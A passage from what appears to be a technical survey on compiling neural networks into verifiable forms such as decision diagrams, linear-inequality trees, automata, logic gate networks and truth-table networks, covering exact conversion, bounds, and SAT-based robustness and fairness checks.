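| 1 | 1.1A + 0.9B − 1.1C ≥ 0.6 | 1.2A + B − C ≥ 0.5 | exactly 4 inputs |

When the two counts are equal, the circuits must agree with each other and with the original on every input. One decimal place is therefore enough to compile this neuron exactly. For the neuron with three weights of 0.34, rounding the weights down to one digit gives a neuron that never fires, while rounding them up to 0.4 gives one that fires only when all three inputs are on. The original neuron's count is therefore 0 or 1, and running it with all three inputs on determines which.

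In a network, the signs of the later weights determine whether the compiler bounds a hidden neuron from above or below. To get an upper circuit for the output, the compiler uses the upper circuit of each hidden neuron with a positive outgoing weight and the lower circuit of each one with a negative outgoing weight. To get a lower circuit for the output, it does the opposite. Each hidden neuron therefore needs two circuits, and the gap between the bounds can widen at every layer.

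An interrupted exact compilation can also provide bounds. Suppose a search on the example neuron has covered the four inputs with C off and found that the neuron fires on three of them. The four inputs with C on are unexplored, so the neuron fires on between 3 and 7 inputs in total. For a safety claim, every unexplored input has to count as possibly bad. If a search has covered 99% of a region of 15.7 billion images without finding a bad one, there could still be 157 million bad images in the rest.

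The constants 0 and 1 are valid lower and upper circuits for any function, but tighter bounds may need circuits that are too large to build. De Colnet and Mengel's theorem covers all strong approximations by d-DNNFs, including those with errors on only one side. A loose upper circuit can still be enough for a proof if it outputs 0 on every input the safety rule forbids.

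## Networks with real-valued inputs, memory or text

The compilers described so far need 0/1 inputs and step activations. Most networks in use take real numbers, and some take sequences of any length. ReLU networks still have an exact translation, but it supports fewer fast queries. For networks that process sequences or text, researchers usually use a surrogate, so a proof about the surrogate may not hold for the original network.

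### ReLU networks as trees of inequalities

A ReLU neuron is on when it passes on its weighted sum and off when it outputs 0. Once we know which neurons are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries and applies one linear function in each. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves the converse, that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network.

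Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, use a network with two hidden neurons that computes the distance between two numbers x and y:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y), h₂ = ReLU(y − x), output = h₁ + h₂.

Two neurons have four on/off patterns.

| h₁ | h₂ | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x > y | x − y |
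| off | on | y > x | y − x |
| off | off | x = y | 0 |
| on | on | x > y and y > x: never | none |

When x = y, the formula x − y also gives 0, so the third row can be merged into the first. The network then becomes a single test of whether x ≥ y, with the leaf x − y if true and y − x if false.

Schlüter and colleagues call this kind of diagram a typed affine decision structure, or TADS. Its nodes test linear inequalities and its leaves contain linear functions, with constants allowed in both. "Typed" means that two diagrams can be joined only if one has as many outputs as the other has inputs. A compiler can build a TADS layer by layer, substituting each layer's linear functions into the tests of the next. For a classifier, it adds a small diagram that compares the class scores and picks the highest.

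Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, applied the same idea to a network trained to compute x². It had four hidden neurons with leaky ReLU activations, which scale negative sums down instead of replacing them with 0. Four neurons give 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but many of the paths contradict themselves, for example by requiring x to be below −1.16 and then above 0.32. Removing these paths left five leaves:

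| Range of x | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The table makes it easy to check a property such as "the output is never negative", which is true of x². Solving each line for 0 shows that the network's output is negative for every x between about −0.12 and 0.21. The table gives this whole range, whereas testing individual inputs could only find examples within it.

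Aytekin's claim that any network is a decision tree holds only approximately for finite trees if the network uses smooth activations such as the sigmoid. These activations have no linear pieces, so an exact tree would need infinitely many branches at a single neuron.

Even for ReLU networks, the equivalence holds for exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its intermediate results. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* that their trees match the original networks up to machine precision. That is close enough for most purposes, but the tree and the network could still classify an input differently if it lies almost exactly on a boundary.

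### Queries that become harder

In an OBDD, no path tests a variable twice, so each path has at least one input that follows it. Finding a path to a bad result therefore proves that a bad input exists. This doesn't hold when the tests are inequalities, because the inequalities along a path can contradict each other.

Suppose we want to check that the distance network outputs at least 0.5 whenever x − y is at least 0.7. The diagram for violations first tests whether x − y ≥ 0.7, then whether x ≥ y, and finally whether the output is below 0.5. It has two paths that end in "violation":

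- x − y ≥ 0.7, x ≥ y and x − y < 0.5;
- x − y ≥ 0.7, x < y and y − x < 0.5.

No input satisfies all the conditions on either path, so the rule holds, but the linear-time test for OBDDs would report a violation. To avoid this, a verifier must check whether the inequalities on each path have a common solution. This is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the query is still tractable if the diagram is a tree.

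Merging equivalent nodes makes the diagram smaller but can make this query intractable, because a merged diagram may have exponentially more paths than nodes. For example, any CNF formula can be written as a diagram that tests the literals of the first clause one at a time, moves to the next clause as soon as a literal is true, and rejects the input if none is. This diagram has one node for each literal in the formula, and it works with real inputs if the tests have the form "x₁ ≥ 0.5". Deciding whether it accepts any input is then the SAT problem.

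| Question | OBDD | Tree of linear inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Does any input give a bad result? | linear time | one linear program per path to a bad leaf |
| How many inputs do? | linear-time count | a volume, hard to compute exactly in many dimensions |
| Do two networks always agree? | polynomial, with a shared order | polynomial in the number of regions |
| What if one input has a fixed value? | linear time | linear time, but new contradictions may appear |

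Counting changes most when inputs are real-valued, because a region of such inputs usually contains infinitely many points. The nearest equivalent is the fraction of the region's volume where the network violates the property. This is easy to compute for a few polygons in a plane, but computing the exact volume of even one region is #P-hard when the number of dimensions can grow.

Comparing two networks works better. Schlüter and colleagues subtract one network's TADS from the other's, which takes time quadratic in the number of regions. The networks are equivalent if the result is 0 everywhere. Otherwise, it shows where they differ, which output is larger and by how much. The same method can check whether the networks differ by more than a chosen tolerance, which is often more useful than testing for exact equality.

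A TADS has no unique smallest form, so one can't test whether two diagrams are equivalent by checking whether they are identical. Fixing the order of the tests, as in an OBDD, would be impractical because the tests in later layers depend on which earlier neurons are on, and with real weights two of these tests are almost never the same. Schlüter and colleagues estimate that the size of ordered diagrams would typically be doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

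### Input dimensions and tree size

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, but calls finding and storing all its regions a challenge. The networks used as a standard test case for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each have 300 hidden neurons, and therefore 2^300, or about 10^90, possible on/off patterns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the system as using 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs.

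Most of those patterns can't occur, because there are only five inputs. In a space with d dimensions, m flat boundaries create at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of m. For the 50 neurons in the first layer and five inputs, the limit is 2,369,936. Each later layer can divide every existing region into at most that many parts, so the limit for all six layers is about 2 × 10^38. This is far below 10^90 but still far too many to store, although the actual number may be much smaller.

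There is no such reduction for an image with 784 pixels. When a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, its neurons can switch independently, so the 50 neurons of the first layer alone allow 2^50 patterns.

Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* when they tried to verify robustness on MNIST digits. They compiled the network only for the region around one image, placing the region's inequalities at the top of the diagram and cutting every path that contradicted them. Even so, working directly with all 784 pixels succeeded only for quite small networks.

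They therefore reduced the number of inputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. Their network had five layers of ten neurons and received only an image's position along the first few of these directions.

| Inputs to the network | Test accuracy | Nodes in the region's TADS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | about 74% | about 4,600 |
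| 784 | 91% | not reported |

The two TADS are for regions around different images, so the 90-fold increase in size is only a rough guide. The network correctly classified an image of a 9, but the smaller TADS showed a nearby area where it gave a different answer. Nolte and colleagues picked a point there and turned it back into an image. It still looked like a 9, but the network classified it as a 5.

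A proof in the reduced space can also cover changes to all 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by up to 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves each of the network's inputs by at most 0.3. So if the network gives the same answer everywhere within 0.3 of an image's position in the reduced space, it is robust to all such pixel changes. If the answer does change somewhere in that range, the network may still be robust to them, because reaching that point may require larger changes to the pixels.

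This proof applies to the network together with the step that reduces its inputs, so a deployed system must include both. It doesn't apply to the original 784-input network. Nolte and colleagues see no disadvantage in changing a network to make it verifiable, as long as it stays accurate enough. This seems reasonable, but 74% accuracy on digits is low.

Monke and colleagues limit the tree's size by building only the branches that at least one training example follows. Their program, RENTT, finds these branches by running the training data through the network. Each level of the tree therefore has at most one node per training example. On three small data sets, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact converter. By extrapolation, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes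 to convert and require 31 to 630 GB of memory.

RENTT is exact wherever it has built a branch, so it is useful for explaining decisions on familiar data. It can't prove that a network has no bad inputs, because a bad input may well lie in a region with no training examples. Users can add branches when new patterns appear, but a proof would require a branch for every pattern that can occur.

### Recurrent networks and automata

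A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its state, a list of numbers that is its only record of the earlier symbols. If the sequences have a fixed length and the activations are piecewise linear, one can copy the network once for each step and convert the copies into a single tree. Each path then needs a test for every neuron at every step, so a network of 100 neurons that reads 20 symbols would need 2,000 tests per path. No single tree of this kind covers sequences of every length.

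A finite automaton can cover them, because it also reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, look for one with Angluin's learning algorithm, the method that Shih adapted to learn OBDDs. The network answers membership queries by classifying a sequence. Equivalence queries are harder, since there are infinitely many sequences and the network's state consists of real numbers. Shih could use a SAT solver for this step, but Weiss and colleagues use an approximate test:

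1. They group the network's possible states into clusters, starting with a single cluster that contains them all.
2. They feed the same sequences to the network and the proposed automaton, shortest first, and record which automaton state goes with each cluster.
3. If the network accepts a sequence that the automaton rejects, or the reverse, that sequence is a counterexample, and the learner uses it to correct the automaton.
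4. If two sequences lead to the same cluster but to different automaton states, there must be some ending that the automaton accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. They run the network on both sequences with this ending added.
5. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either one, they have a counterexample. Otherwise the network also treats the two sequences differently, so they split the cluster and start the comparison again.
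6. If the comparison reaches no more new clusters and finds no conflict, they accept the automaton.

Every counterexample is real, because the network has classified that exact sequence. But the test can accept an automaton that doesn't match the network, because the test explores each cluster from only one of its states, and another state in the same cluster might behave differently later. In one experiment, the test accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

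The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages of 0s and 1s, such as all strings that don't contain 000. They recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, the method found exactly the language that the network had been trained on.

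Weiss and colleagues also trained two networks to recognize balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can do this at every depth, because it would have to count without limit. Each counterexample extended the automaton by one level of nesting, until both automata handled eight levels. One network wrongly accepted an unbalanced string, which was among the last counterexamples, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. When they searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only two and three levels.

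Extraction failed on a network trained to recognize simple email addresses. The network had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 178 seconds the learner proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random guessing, and it found nothing better within the 400-second limit. But within seconds the search had found that the network wrongly accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction was still useful, because this counterexample is valid regardless of the automaton's accuracy.

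Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to treat this way. They can still answer membership queries, but each new token (a word or part of a word) can depend on all the tokens before it, rather than on a state of fixed size. A transformer with a limited context is still a finite-state machine in principle, with one state for each possible context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens give about 10^4,699 states, so extraction is practical only if far fewer states are enough to describe the model's behaviour on the task.

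### Control policies

A control policy chooses an action from measurements such as the position and speed of a car. Researchers often train a neural network to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives rewards. A decision tree is much easier to verify but harder to train directly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) introduces VIPER, which trains the network first and then fits a tree to imitate it.

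VIPER lets the current tree control the system, records the situations that arise, and computes the action the network would take in each. It adds these situations and actions to its data and fits a new tree. After several rounds it returns the best tree. The tree is in control during data collection because its mistakes lead to situations that would not arise under the network's control.

VIPER also pays more attention to situations where a mistake would be costly. As *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, explains, it samples each situation s with the weight

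V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the network stays in control and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the system first takes action a. If V is 10 and the worst action is worth 9.8, the weight is only 0.2. If the worst action causes a crash worth −50, the weight is 60, so VIPER samples that situation 300 times as often.

Nothing guarantees that the tree will match the network. VIPER builds on DAgger, an imitation method whose theoretical guarantees don't carry over to decision trees. VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that some are too deep for a person to follow, even though a computer can list the rules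 behind each action.

A proof about a VIPER tree applies to the deployed system if the tree controls that system. If the developer deploys the network instead, perhaps because it performs better, the proof does not guarantee anything about the system's actions. The tree and the network may disagree in the rare situation that the proof was supposed to cover.

An exact conversion removes this problem. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that the weights of a ReLU policy network with one output can be used to build a tree that gives the same output as the network on every input. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, do the same for controllers that choose among several actions. They verify the tree but keep using the original network as the controller.

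The algorithm tracks which inputs can reach each node. If some turn a neuron on and others turn it off, the algorithm splits the node on that neuron. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, it splits on which action has the highest score, and creates a leaf when the same action has the highest score for all the remaining inputs. It never creates a branch that no input can reach. The number of nodes therefore grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer.

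Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on MountainCar, a standard simulation of a car climbing a hill, and up to twice as fast on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. The gain may be smaller on CartPole partly because it has four inputs, while MountainCar has two. A layer of 50 neurons can divide a two-dimensional space into at most 1,276 regions and a four-dimensional space into at most 251,176.

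Even with an exact tree, proving a claim such as "the pole never falls" requires equations for how the cart and pole move, because each action changes the controller's next input. The proof applies only to a cart and pole that obey those equations, and a real cart with a worn wheel might not.

### Language models and rules about text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A user may want its output to follow a rule, such as containing a certain word or using only permitted commands. Blocking tokens that break the rule immediately isn't always enough, because the model can write itself into a position from which it can no longer satisfy the rule. The probability of each next token should instead be proportional to

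P(token | text so far) × P(the rule will hold | text so far and token).

The language model gives the first factor directly. The second requires summing the probabilities of every continuation that satisfies the rule, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens.

Ctrl-G, a method published in 2024, replaces the language model with a simpler one, a hidden Markov model (HMM), for the second factor only. It fits the HMM to text that the language model generated. An HMM moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and produces one token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Ctrl-G expresses the rule as a finite automaton that reads the same tokens.

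The HMM and the automaton both read from left to right, so a computer can track them together. For each pair of an HMM state h and an automaton state q, it calculates the probability R that the rule will hold after m more tokens:

R(h, q, m) = the sum, over every next state h′ and token v, of P(h′ | h) × P(v | h′) × R(h′, q′, m − 1),

where q′ is the automaton's state after it reads v. With no tokens left, R is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 if it doesn't. An HMM with 1,000 states and an automaton with 20 have 20,000 pairs, so the computer can fill in the values step by step without listing any continuations.

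This is a form of weighted model counting, in which each satisfying input counts in proportion to its probability. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* describes the general version, which multiplies a compiled rule by a probability model that divides up the variables in the same way, then sums the result exactly. A transformer lacks this structure, so the method needs the HMM.

A small example shows which part is exact. Suppose a language model has two tokens left to write, each either "a" or "b", and must use "b" at least once. The model assigns probability 0.9 to "a" and 0.1 to "b", while a one-state HMM assigns probability 0.2 to "b" at every step.

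| First token | Language model | Chance that the rule will hold (HMM) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

If the first token is "a", "a" gets a weight of 0 at the second step because choosing it again would break the rule. The second token must therefore be "b". The output always satisfies the rule, even if the HMM is inaccurate.

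The probabilities do depend on the HMM. Suppose the language model would actually follow "a" with "b" only 5% of the time. The correct products are then 0.045 and 0.10, so the first token should be "a" with probability 0.31 instead of 0.64. A poor HMM can make the text unnatural or steer it towards the wrong continuations, but the text will still follow the rule.

The guarantee requires the HMM to give every token some probability in every state, because otherwise the HMM may exclude allowed continuations. It also requires enough remaining tokens to satisfy the rule, and an automaton that handles every way of splitting a word into tokens, since a forbidden word can appear as one token or several.

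Complex rules can make the automaton too large. To require ten particular words in any order, it must track which ones have already appeared, which takes at least 2^10 = 1,024 states. Combining several compiled rules can also make the result too large, as it does with neurons. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* notes that the most common shortcut is to treat the rules as independent. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong. For example, if "contains a digit" and "contains no digit" each have a probability of one half, the shortcut gives a probability of one quarter for both together, but the true probability is 0. A text generator that relied on such an estimate could continue towards a goal it can't reach, so it would lose the hard guarantee as well as the accurate probabilities.

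The HMM also can't show how safe the language model is without the rule, because rare outputs have little influence on the fitted HMM.

An automaton must be able to check the rule from the tokens. The rule can require a product code to have eight digits or forbid a list of phrases, but an automaton can't check whether a medical instruction is correct. A model that may not use a certain phrase can also often express the same meaning in other words.

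## Training networks that are easy to compile

The methods so far start from a network that is already trained. Another approach is to choose an architecture in which every unit of the trained network is a Boolean function small enough to write down. Each unit is then easy to compile, although combining the units can still be hard. The restrictions on the architecture also usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

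The main restriction is on fan-in, the number of input bits a unit receives. *LogicNets* (2020), a method for running networks on reconfigurable chips, treats a neuron with X input bits as a truth table with 2^X rows. Running the neuron on every possible input fills in the table, whatever the neuron's weights and activation function. The table has 64 rows for 6 input bits but 1,048,576 for 20, as *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) points out.

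### Logic gate networks

Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced logic gate networks in 2022. Each unit reads only two bits from the layer below. In the original design, these inputs are chosen at random before training and then stay fixed. A truth table for two bits has four rows, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates. They include "and", "or", "xor" (true when the inputs differ), the two constants, and gates that pass on one input.

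Training adjusts numbers in small steps, so it can't switch directly from one gate to another. Each unit therefore has 16 adjustable scores, z₁ to z₁₆, and a softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1:

weight of gate i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₆)].

Each gate also has a version for inputs between 0 and 1. For example, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. During training, the unit outputs the weighted average of all 16 gates. Afterwards, hardening keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most gates on.

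A hardened network is a Boolean circuit with no real numbers. As with rounded weights, a proof about the circuit applies to the deployed system if the developer deploys the hardened network.

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) shows how hardening can pick the wrong gate. Its example unit has weight 0.4 on "a", 0.3 on "b" and 0.3 on "a or b".

| a | b | Trained unit | "a" | "a or b" |
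|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit behaves most like "a or b", but hardening picks "a" because it has the largest single weight. To avoid this, Rüttgers and colleagues train four numbers per unit, one for each row of the truth table, and round each to 0 or 1.

### Reducing the loss at hardening

The loss is small on handwritten digits and larger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) reported a loss of about 3% on CIFAR-10 for the original method and found that it grew with depth. In a network with 12 layers of 256,000 gates, 49.81% of the units had not settled on a gate by the end of training.

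Their remedy is to add random noise to the scores and compute the network's output using only the top-scoring gate. They use the softmax average only to work out how to adjust the scores. This cut the loss by 98%, left no unsettled units, and made training 4.5 times faster. The best accuracy across the noise settings they tested was 57.8%.

Other methods change the wiring or the set of gates. *LILogic Net* (2025) trains the connections as well as the gates, and its final loss was below 0.1 percentage points. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports that removing the two constant gates reduced the loss significantly. A constant gate discards its inputs, and the discarded information adds up over many layers. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes training with hard choices of both gates and connections, so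 the trained network is already the deployed circuit and hardening does not change it.

A network can perform as well after hardening as before and still be far from the best available circuit. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, also proves that high confidence in every gate doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the correct output is 10, and the network sums 1,000 gates, each with weight 0.99 on the constant 0 and 0.01 on the constant 1. The sum during training is exactly 10. Hardening turns every gate into 0, so the sum becomes 0. Setting any ten gates to 1 and the rest to 0 would have given the correct output.

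In Gerlach's CIFAR-10 experiments, fixing the gates during training usually worked better than hardening them at the end. It raised accuracy from 64.6% to 66.4% in one small convolutional network and from 59.3% to 60.8% in another. Simply fixing all gates at once did about as well as using more complex schedules. The most accurate network in these experiments reached 71.4%. Rüttgers and colleagues cite a 2024 convolutional logic gate network that reached 85% with fewer than 29 million gates.

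### Truth-table networks

A truth-table network has fewer, larger units. Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi (2022), in *Truth-Table Net*, mostly used convolution filters with nine binary inputs, real weights and a binary output. One of their examples is even smaller. It reads four pixels with weights 10, −1, 3 and −5, and fires when the weighted sum is positive. Trying all 16 inputs gives a truth table that simplifies to

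x₀ or (x₂ and not x₃).

The pixel x₁ drops out because its weight is too small to change any output.

Filters in later layers would normally have too many possible inputs to list. With 32 channels and a 2 by 2 window, a filter reads 128 bits. Splitting the channels into 16 groups and letting each filter read only one group reduces this to 8 bits.

*Truth Table Net*, a 2024 version by Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, allows up to 16 inputs per filter, which gives a truth table of up to 65,536 rows. Each filter contains two layers of real-valued weights with a nonlinear activation between them, so it can compute functions that no single step neuron can, such as XOR.

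The tables also simplify verification. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the network converts the pixels to bits, the attack can flip only some of them, and the truth tables show which filters those flips can affect. In the example above, if x₀ is 1 and the attack cannot flip it, the filter outputs 1 whatever the other bits are, so the verifier can replace it with a constant. For MNIST with ε = 0.3, the 2022 method needed about 4,000 clauses per image, compared with 21,000 for a BNN.

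The next table gives results from 2024. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change.

| Images | ε | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.33% | 95.12% | 0.012 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.43% | 66.24% | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.23% | 32.32% | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.13% | 21.08% | 0.04 |

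No image timed out. The 2022 version was slower, at about half a second per image, but reached a verified accuracy of 86.24% on MNIST with ε = 0.3. Some of that robustness probably comes from rounding. The network first rounds each pixel to steps of 0.61, so a change of up to 0.3 can move a pixel by at most one step.

Benamira and colleagues also compared their networks with ordinary ones checked by α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier for real-valued networks. Their networks took an average of 0.06 seconds to verify on MNIST, compared with 96 seconds for the ordinary ones, and 0.14 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 175. Because the two methods verified different networks, the results support training networks to be easy to verify but don't show that existing networks can be verified faster.

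Explicit rules also let a developer edit the network. In 2022, Benamira and colleagues deleted some very specific rules they suspected of overfitting. On MNIST, this raised verified accuracy from 79.93% to 80.36% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.06 points. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) describes how to extract a complete rule set equivalent to the network. A further step reduces the number of rules but can lower accuracy, so the shorter set may no longer match the network exactly.

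### Robustness and fairness over all pairs of inputs

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked properties that cover every pair of similar inputs, not just inputs near a test example. Their fairness property requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, get the same classification. Their robustness property requires the same for two people who differ only slightly, and only in numerical features.

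Almost every classifier violates such a rule in some borderline cases, so Kresse and colleagues apply it only when the network's confidence on the first input is above a threshold κ. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the output gates that are on. If 120 gates are on for one class and 30 for the other, the confidence is 120/150 = 0.8.

The formula for a violation contains two copies of the network and requires that

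- both inputs are valid, with exactly one value for each categorical feature;
- the inputs are similar in the stated sense;
- the confidence on the first input is above κ;
- the two predicted classes differ.

The encoding compares class scores by sorting each group of output bits, which makes it easy to tell which group has more 1s. If the SAT solver finds no solution, the property holds for every pair. A binary search then finds the lowest safe κ to within 0.05.

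They trained networks with three layers of 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 gates on five tabular datasets, with five random seeds for each size. The last column shows the networks for which the fairness search reached an answer within eight hours.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | up to 100 gates per layer |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 7 | 2 | all |
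| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 | all |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 60,798 | 8 | 3 | all |
| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 7 | 5 | all |

On the larger German Credit networks, the solver finished only one search, the one for gender on a network with 150 gates per layer. German Credit has the most features, and Kresse and colleagues suggest that a larger input encoding, especially with more numerical features, slows the solver. The solver tended to be faster on datasets with more classes, probably because confidence then takes fewer distinct values.

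Single queries could be much quicker. For a COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer and a German Credit network with 50, every query took less than ten seconds. Queries took longest near the threshold at which the network becomes fair.

A guarantee can also be empty if its confidence threshold is so high that no valid input reaches it. Kresse and colleagues checked for this by using the solver to search for an input with the required confidence. In the robustness tests on Adult, no valid input reached the threshold when numerical features could shift by four or five steps.

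The size of the output layer affected running time most. On Adult, enlarging the earlier layers while keeping 150 output gates increased the time only slightly, but enlarging the output layer increased it substantially. The network with the larger output layer was also slightly more accurate, at 83.4% compared with 82.6%.

Each gate has two inputs, so a gate in the third layer depends on at most 2^3 = 8 input bits. Any function of eight bits has an OBDD with at most 77 decision nodes, so each output gate is easy to compile by itself. Comparing the class scores is the difficult part because it combines all the output gates, many of which share inputs.

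### Why a Boolean circuit may not be tractable

A hardened network is a netlist, meaning a list of gates and the connections between them. It is easy to encode for a SAT solver because each gate needs one new variable and at most four clauses, one for each row of its truth table. A network of 900 gates therefore needs at most 3,600 clauses. Building the netlist is quick, but counting may still be slow, as it may be after joining the neuron circuits of Shi and colleagues.

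A small logic gate network with three inputs shows the problem:

- Layer 1: g₁ = A xor B, g₂ = B xor C, g₃ = A xor C.
- Layer 2: g₄ = g₁ and g₂, g₅ = g₃.
- Layer 3: output = g₄ and g₅.

The network fires only if A, B and C all differ from one another, which is impossible for three bits, so it never fires. The netlist has six gates and takes only 20 clauses, but the counting method for d-DNNFs gives the wrong answer because the two sides of each and-gate share variables. The table gives the share of inputs that turn each gate on.

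| Gate | Share found by multiplying | True share |
|---|---|---|
| g₁, g₂, g₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g₄ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Output | 1/8 | 0 |

The method would wrongly report that the network outputs 1 on one of the eight inputs, and the quick satisfiability test would also fail. A SAT solver would correctly find no solution, and a compiler would reduce the network to the constant 0, but both have to work out how the gates interact.

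Even two-layer logic gate networks are hard to analyze in the worst case, because they can encode any formula whose clauses have three literals. For each clause, the first layer joins two literals with "or" and passes on the third, and the second layer joins the results with "or". Each output gate for class 1 represents one clause, and constant gates for class 2 ensure that class 1 wins only when every clause holds. The inputs in class 1 are then the formula's solutions, so finding or counting them is as hard as finding or counting those solutions. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete.

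With more layers, a logic gate network can represent any CNF formula with a modest number of gates. As with BNNs, some small networks therefore have no small DNNF, d-DNNF, SDD or OBDD. Trained networks may be much easier to compile, but Kresse et al. and Benamira et al. used SAT solvers, so their results don't show how large the compiled forms would be.

### Fan-in, width and wiring

Limiting a unit's fan-in limits the size of its compiled form. The table gives an upper limit on the decision nodes an OBDD needs to represent a function with the stated number of inputs. It also gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of truth-table networks from 2024.

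| Inputs per filter | Truth-table rows | OBDD nodes, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 77.5% |
| 8 | 256 | 77 | 81.2% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 765 | 84.3% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8,445 | 86.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 131,069 | 87.8% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 1,114,109 | 89.1% |

Four more inputs add only one to four percentage points of accuracy but multiply the limit on the diagram's size by 8 to 16. These networks also begin with an ordinary convolution layer that has real weights. Their Boolean part takes its input from that layer instead of from the pixels, so a proof about pixels would have to cover the first layer too. Without that layer, a network with 12 inputs per filter reached 70.75% accuracy.

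Limiting the width of the first layer helps keep the whole compiled network small. Suppose the first layer has w gates with two inputs each. An OBDD for the network reads the inputs one at a time and has to store at most one bit per gate. This bit is the input already read if the OBDD has read only one, and the gate's output if it has read both. Each level therefore has at most 2^w nodes, which is about a million for 20 gates and 10^15 for 50. A filter with nine inputs can require six bits instead of one, which raises the limit to 2^(6w).

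The real number depends on how many gates are partly read at once, which depends on the wiring. Small convolution windows keep the number of partly read gates low, as in Shih's network, but random wiring does not. If the diagram has read a random half of the inputs, about half of the gates have one input read and one unread. A better variable order can lower this number, but probably not by much when each input feeds several gates. Local connections are therefore better for compilation than random ones, even if both give two inputs per gate.

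The strictest option is a tree in which every input and every gate feeds only one later gate. The two sides of a gate then never share variables, so multiplication and addition give the correct count for all 16 gates. But such a tree can't compute even the three-input example neuron. Once A and B are set, the neuron will either never fire, fire only if C is off, or always fire. A gate that joins A and B outputs only one bit, which can't distinguish these three cases. The same problem arises for the other two pairs of inputs.

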